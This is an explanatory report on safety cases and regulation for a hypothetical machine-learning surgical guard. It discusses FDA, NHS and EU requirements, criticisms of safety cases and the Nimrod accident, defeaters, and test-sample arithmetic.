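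The pass mark is the most serious gap. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Acceptance criteria should come from the requirements that developers set at the start of design, but she notes that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative devices, a question she thinks should arguably come before the others. For the duct guard, hazard analysis answers this question by deriving the 2% limit from an acceptable injury rate.

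For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted by Innolitics). In gallbladder surgery these standards could be very different, because surgeons rarely achieve the critical view of safety in everyday practice.

The clinical analogy is therefore a sensible guide to collecting evidence, but it gives little reason to think the evidence is sufficient. A manufacturer would still need an argument connecting the test scores to harm.

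### Less evidence before sale and more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a premarket study examines one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

The duct guard illustrates this trade. Suppose the FDA let the manufacturer show a miss rate below 4% before sale instead of 2%. The test would shrink from 149 approaches without a miss to 74. If the true rate turned out to be 4%, 100 hospitals would expect about 2.5 cautery injuries in the first three months, compared with 1.25 at a 2% rate. A review of all 625 approaches in that period would have an 87% chance of raising the alarm. The risk to patients is small if somebody does the review, but every three months the panel would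 have to judge more than four times as many approaches as in the original test.

The trade would therefore save the manufacturer time before launch but would not reduce its total work. Without the review, the trade would only weaken the standard. The FDA has also asked who should be responsible for monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That question should be settled before the uncertainty is accepted.

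Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed some trade of this kind, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA could do under current law. Mondaq's article says the approach would almost certainly need new statutes. Lenz thinks the ideas for assessment before sale fit existing processes, but that monitoring may need new powers.

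The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). The director of its digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)), and a draft is on the priority list for fiscal 2027. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away.

The existing regulatory routes remain open. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, which includes a language model, through the 510(k) route in December 2025. The model handles the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. This resembles the duct guard, where a conventional controller acts on the network's output. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right, since a cleared product may not be on sale.

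### Clinical safety cases in England

Two NHS standards require safety cases for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Each standard requires a registered clinician to oversee the work as clinical safety officer. The manufacturer or user organisation keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

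The standards apply in addition to device law. They would probably cover the duct guard's display, since it gives clinicians electronic information, but it is less clear whether they would cover the circuit that cuts the power.

The second safety case is useful because a hospital knows things that a manufacturer does not. During a DCB0160 review, the hospital would be well placed to notice, for example, that it had bought instruments with a different printed pattern. A weakness is that the people who judge each safety case work for, or on behalf of, the organisation that wrote it.

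For learned components, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* explains how to apply AMLAS in health care. It fills several gaps that the two manufacturers had found in the method:

- **Hospitals.** The manufacturer and the hospital agree who will integrate, monitor and change the component. A manufacturer that claims it can do this without the hospital needs clear evidence.
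- **Drift.** The network gets its own safety requirement for changes in the data, which the manufacturer sets in the requirements stage and satisfies at deployment.
- **Bias.** The manufacturer looks for bias under each of the four data headings, and doesn't assume that old records from the right hospital are unbiased.

The guidance also recommends involving clinicians at specific points, including when engineers describe the operating environment, write the requirements and check the data. For the duct guard, a surgeon might point out that smoke is worst when the cautery is on, and an engineer sampling frames at random could miss this.

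NHS Digital also recommends requirements for qualities that are hard to measure, such as trust and explainability. This is the weakest part of the guidance, because NHS Digital acknowledges that people define these terms differently but gives no method for deciding when a component has enough of either quality. For the duct guard, "surgeons can tell whether the network is marking a duct" would be a better requirement than "surgeons trust it", because an experiment could show whether it is met.

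### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a manufacturer to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and show that its device meets a list of general safety and performance requirements. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body usually checks this before the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and sell the device. The duct guard would probably be in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, because it controls an instrument that can burn tissue.

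The AI Act adds duties to this process. AI in a medical device is "high-risk" under the Act if device law requires a notified body to assess the device, so the duct guard's network would qualify. The manufacturer would then have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer could put all of this in the same technical file, and the notified body would assess the requirements of the Act and of device law together.

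These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The date could matter less if the EU adopts the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to apply most of the Act's duties to device manufacturers only through device law.

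The Act's data requirements are close to those of AMLAS. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. But accuracy only has to be "appropriate", and the Act gives no figure for a network that marks a bile duct. The manufacturer has to propose the 2% limit and persuade the notified body that it is strict enough. The manufacturer could use a safety case to do this, though neither law requires one.

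## How far a finished safety case can be trusted

A notified body or hospital that receives the duct guard's safety case has to decide how far to trust it. The manufacturer wrote it, chose which evidence to include and wants to sell the guard. Safety engineers have argued for years over how much trust such documents deserve, mostly in the context of aircraft and oil platforms.

### Starting from the conclusion

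The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, who examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who write a safety case know from the start what it has to conclude, so they tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook the rest. A safety case can therefore look convincing even if the system is unsafe.

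Suppose the network misses the duct in one of the 149 test approaches. The engineers study that recording closely, notice that it is blurred, and exclude it because blurred video is outside the operating conditions. This may be fair, but nobody studied the other 148 recordings as closely, and some of those may be blurred too. After adding one replacement recording, the manufacturer truthfully reports 149 approaches without a miss.

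Few people in the field dispute that this bias exists. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without it. People disagree about whether somebody else can correct it. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that this bias is why the British and Australian offshore regulators emphasise challenging each safety case so strongly, and that Leveson pays too little attention to their role. He helped develop the British offshore regime, so he is defending his own work, but his reply is reasonable where the regulator has enough skilled staff and sees enough of the evidence. In the example, a reviewer could spot the problem only if the manufacturer handed over the list of excluded recordings and the reason for each exclusion.

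Leveson also objects that engineers use safety cases to justify designs they have already finished. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) defend the approach in *Safety Cases*. In a version of that paper, Habli and colleagues reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. AMLAS, for instance, starts before anyone has trained a network. Habli and colleagues do accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism.

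### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The faults he listed included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits that checked only the process, and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case for the duct guard could easily have the same faults. An auditor could confirm that a data report exists without checking whether its recordings include smoke, and engineers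 could write the whole document without watching an operation.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod aircraft as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. It says the accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's own remedy was to reform safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases". In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to writing safety cases. Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too much on this one badly run example.

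Wilkinson is right that one bad safety case does not discredit the rest. But the Nimrod safety case weakens his reply about outside challenge, because the arrangements for it included an independent adviser. A bad safety case can also do more harm than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for danger. *Probative Blindness* uses its title phrase for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted, and reports that such activities occur in daily safety work as well as before accidents.

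### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson's most contested statement is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support her. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer or more common when the rules changed.

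Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, a consultancy. It found good support for the view that the British rules improved how companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on whether they improved safety culture. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review is useful evidence of what companies thought of the rules, but it does not measure accidents. Wilkinson accepts that few rigorous studies exist. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

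Habli and colleagues agree that there has been very little research on whether safety cases work. Hawkins, one of those colleagues, also led the work on AMLAS, which makes this admission more persuasive than the same point from a critic. They reply that one could ask the same question about any safety activity. Wilkinson makes a similar point about detailed rules, which also amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. This is a fair defence against replacing safety cases with another untested method, but it gives a hospital no reason to believe that having a safety case makes the duct guard safer.

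Researchers could test part of the question, whether a safety case helps reviewers or reassures them too much, without waiting for accidents. They could plant known faults in the technical file of an invented device, give half the reviewers a safety case along with the file, and compare how many faults each group finds.

Hospitals may also lack the skill to write a good safety case. In 2016 Sujan and colleagues published a cross-industry review of whether healthcare providers should write safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) cites them for the criticism that people writing safety cases get too little guidance on how to argue effectively. A hospital using the duct guard could sensibly limit its safety case to what it knows better than the manufacturer, such as which instruments it buys, and leave the argument about the network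 to the manufacturer.

### How practitioners decide whether to believe a safety case

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 people who write and review assurance cases for real systems. ("Assurance case" also covers properties other than safety, such as security.) The researchers invited 29 people from their own professional networks, and the 19 they interviewed had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for vehicles and three on ones for health systems or medical devices. Two analysts labelled each transcript separately and then discussed their differences.

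All 19 participants had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Only five described checking an argument step by step to see whether each set of premises supports its conclusion, which is the kind of review most likely to find a gap in the reasoning. One participant thought that people trust peer review more than they should. Nine had used checklists.

Twelve participants had used defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One participant's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When staff first searched for defeaters, they discovered about 25 new problems, about 12 of which had no easy fix. This is a single account, but it suggests that ordinary writing and review can leave many problems in place.

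Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. More often, they used the results to explain the state of the work to managers and others. Thirteen mentioned the extra work as a barrier, and 12 poor guidance. Seven raised problems with safety culture, including reluctance to look for faults that somebody would then have to fix.

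The sample is small, and people who know the researchers may share their interest in these methods. The study also can't show whether anyone's confidence was justified, because the researchers did not compare that confidence with how the systems performed.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and colleagues include lists of defeaters in their templates for learned components, and they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If the claim is that the network misses at most 2% of approaches, a test in which it missed the approach in 10 of 149 recordings would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, for example that all 149 recordings came from one hospital. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, to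 find doubts that the safety case's writers would otherwise miss.

Looking for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might be wrong, counters confirmation bias more directly than asking authors to be objective, because it makes finding fault part of the job. But interview participants pointed out that there is no rule for when to stop. In a failure modes and effects analysis, a team can at least finish the list of parts, whereas a team looking for defeaters can always think of another, or stop early because of a deadline.

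Experts also disagree about whether answering a defeater strengthens the argument. Some hold that it only restores the argument to its strength before anyone raised the doubt. Others hold that the argument is now stronger, because somebody tried to break it and failed. For the duct guard, the second view is reasonable if the answer came from a new test that the guard could have failed. It is much less convincing if the manufacturer raised an easy doubt and dismissed it in a sentence.

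Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 builds defeaters into the whole process. As Diemert and colleagues describe it, an assessor looks at a safety case from three perspectives:

- **Positive.** The assessor checks that the argument is sound, and may use subjective probabilities to judge how strongly the evidence supports it.
- **Negative.** The assessor looks for defeaters and tries to resolve each one.
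- **Residual.** Some defeaters remain unresolved, and somebody has to accept them explicitly before the safety case is complete.

Recording the remaining doubts is particularly useful for a learned component, because some of them will probably never go away. A hospital can decide whether to accept a doubt only if the manufacturer has written it down rather than leaving it out to make the argument look finished.

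### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the whole argument. Typically, an assessor gives each piece of evidence a confidence score, and a program combines these into a single score for the top claim. Many methods use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps separate scores for support, counter-evidence and uncertainty.

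Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave an implausible result in at least one case. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

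One of the tests used an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each of its 21 hazards. In the second row of the table, the evidence about one hazard has turned out to be bad, scoring 0.05 for support and 0.90 against. The third row describes the same system and evidence, but the analysts have grouped 19 of the other 20 hazards into one.

| Version of the argument | Support for "safe" | Evidence against | Uncertainty |
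|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, bad evidence for one | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same system, with 19 hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row, one uncontrolled hazard hardly changes the result because good evidence about the others offsets it, yet one uncontrolled hazard is enough to injure a patient. In the third row, support collapses although the system has not changed. With another method, confidence in safety would fall only from 90% to 86% even if the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%.

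Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with a few strange results might still be useful on average, but they object that nobody had shown this. They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether harmless changes in how people write the argument affect the score, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

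Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and two had used one on a real system. These methods also take considerable work. One needs at least three numbers for every element of the argument, so a safety case with 500 elements would need at least 1,500 numbers, most of them based on opinion.

A simpler method counts how many defeaters have been resolved. If the duct guard's manufacturer identifies three and resolves two, its score is "2 out of 3". But the manufacturer could split a resolved defeater about a new camera into separate doubts about colour, sharpness and lens shape, which would raise the score to "4 out of 5" without any new evidence.

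This is no reason to doubt the 95% confidence level used in the duct guard's test, which anyone can recalculate, but a score of 95% for the whole safety case would have no comparable meaning.

### Combining a proof with a test

The duct guard's safety case includes a proof that its controller cuts the power in time and a test of whether its network finds the duct, in which the network made 149 correct marks. The proof and the test support different claims, and even perfect evidence for one claim gives no reason to believe the other. The guard needs both claims to be true, so the argument for its safety is only as strong as the weaker of the two, and usually a little weaker.

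The proof depends on assumptions, such as the limit of 20 mm per second on the tip's speed, and how often they hold in surgery is a statistical question. If at least one assumption fails in 1% of approaches and the network misses the duct in 2%, the guard could fail in up to 3% of approaches. That would be above its permitted failure rate, even though the proof is valid and the network passed its test.

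The manufacturer could instead require the network to miss at most 1%, which takes 299 approaches without a miss. It would also need evidence to support the 1% figure for the assumptions. A method that needs fewer approaches is to count an approach as a failure if the mark is wrong or any assumption of the proof is false. A test of 149 approaches without a failure would then cover both the marks and the assumptions. The recordings would have to be good enough to measure how fast the tip moved.

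Sometimes the two kinds of evidence seem to contradict each other. Imagine that a hospital reports a burned duct, although the mark was in the right place and the verified controller did exactly what the engineers had proved it would do. The log shows that the surgeon's hand slipped and the tip moved at 40 mm per second, so it travelled 3.6 mm instead of 1.8 mm in the 90 ms before the power went off. It had started as little as 4.5 mm from the duct, so it could have ended only 0.9 mm away, and heat spreads 2 mm.

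The hospital's report has to take precedence over the proof, because it is about the real device and the proof is about a model. But the proof makes the investigation easier: if it is valid and the installed program matches the one that engineers verified, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false, and there are only a few to check. The controller could cut the power whenever the tip moves too fast, but this would help only partly, because the tip can speed up between two frames. It would also cause more false power cuts.

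Conversely, a verification tool might find a small change in brightness that makes the mark disappear in a frame the network handled correctly in the test. The test result still stands if that change is rare in real operations, so engineers would have to find out how rare it is. A security reviewer would worry about it even if it is rare, since an attacker could produce it on purpose.

### Relying mainly on proof or mainly on statistics

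Anderson and Dennis come closest to relying mainly on proof, which they use for the whiskers that stop their nuclear robot. A proof covers unusual situations that a test would probably never include, and testing is impractical at the extremely low failure rates Butler and Finelli considered. However, Anderson and Dennis concede that they can't yet base a safety claim on the robot's learned classifier, and the duct guard has no equivalent of the whiskers.

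Borg and colleagues relied on testing for their emergency brake because the tools for proof were immature. Littlewood and Strigini give a more fundamental reason to rely on testing. A failure rate measured under realistic conditions describes how the system performs in use, which is what patients care about, and it includes failures whose causes nobody has guessed. They concede that testing can establish only modest reliability, and only for the environment that the tests represent.

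Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI should combine deduction with statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation. This is sensible, but such a combination still needs a rule for which evidence should support which claim.

A workable rule for the duct guard is that engineers should prove any claim they can state without mentioning the patient's anatomy, such as "The controller cuts the power within 50 ms." The evidence for claims that do mention anatomy, such as "The mark is on the bile duct," has to be mainly statistical. Most of the remaining risk is in the claim about the bile duct, so the safety case as a whole depends more on statistics than on proof.

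### Three defeaters for the duct guard

If a hospital replaces its cameras, the network will have to process pictures from cameras it has never encountered, so the test results become weaker evidence that the installed guard will work. This is a realistic concern because a new endoscope badly disrupted a network in the rabbit experiments.

The direct answer to this defeater is to repeat the test on 149 approaches recorded with the new camera. If 100 hospitals had already switched, they could collect these in about three weeks. Until then, the guard can read the camera's model number and run only if that model is on its list. Engineers can verify this check by conventional methods. This check would not detect a software update or a worn lens, so staff could also point the camera at a printed colour chart before each operation and have the program compare the picture with a stored one. With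 these measures, an assessor could reasonably treat the defeater as resolved.

**The network and the surgeon fail on the same images.** The injury calculation assumes that surgeons catch 9 in 10 of the network's misses. Suppose that surgeons working alone miss the danger in 5% of approaches. If their failures were independent of the network's, both would fail in 0.1% of approaches, causing 0.5 injuries per 10,000 operations. If surgeons failed in every approach that the network missed, there would be 10 injuries per 10,000. The target of 1 is near the optimistic end of this range.

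A simple first step is to show surgeons the frames that the network missed, mixed with similar frames that it marked correctly, and ask them to outline the duct. If they do worse on the missed frames, their failures overlap with the network's. To measure the catch rate, the manufacturer needs the simulator experiment, with 29 different misses and a different surgeon for each. If all 29 surgeons saw the same miss and caught it, the result would show only that this miss is easy to catch.

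Even that experiment misses approaches in which the panel of surgeons made the same mistake as the network, because the panel wouldn't record those as misses. Labels from operations in which the surgeon later exposed the whole duct would reduce this doubt considerably, but surgeons may expose the duct less often in the most difficult operations.

**Unusual anatomy.** In some patients, the ducts join in an unexpected place. As with badly inflamed gallbladders, an acceptable average could hide the danger to these patients. If they account for 1 approach in 50, and the network misses the duct in all of those approaches and no others, it still meets the 2% limit. Each of these patients would then have a 1 in 200 chance of injury, assuming surgeons catch 9 in 10 misses. Surgeons may catch fewer, because the unusual anatomy may confuse them too.

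The manufacturer needs a separate test on patients with unusual anatomy. Showing a 2% limit for these patients requires about 2,980 operations on them. Collecting that many would take about three years of recordings from 100 hospitals, provided surgeons noted the anatomy in their records. The manufacturer could also exclude patients whose scans show unusual anatomy before surgery, although surgeons sometimes discover it only during the operation.

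This evidence would cover only the variants somebody thought to look for. The manufacturer would probably never find enough patients with rarer variants to test. Under Assurance 2.0, it would have to record this gap as a residual doubt, estimate how many patients the gap affects, and have a named person accept it. A hospital could then tell its surgeons not to rely on the guard when the anatomy looks unusual.
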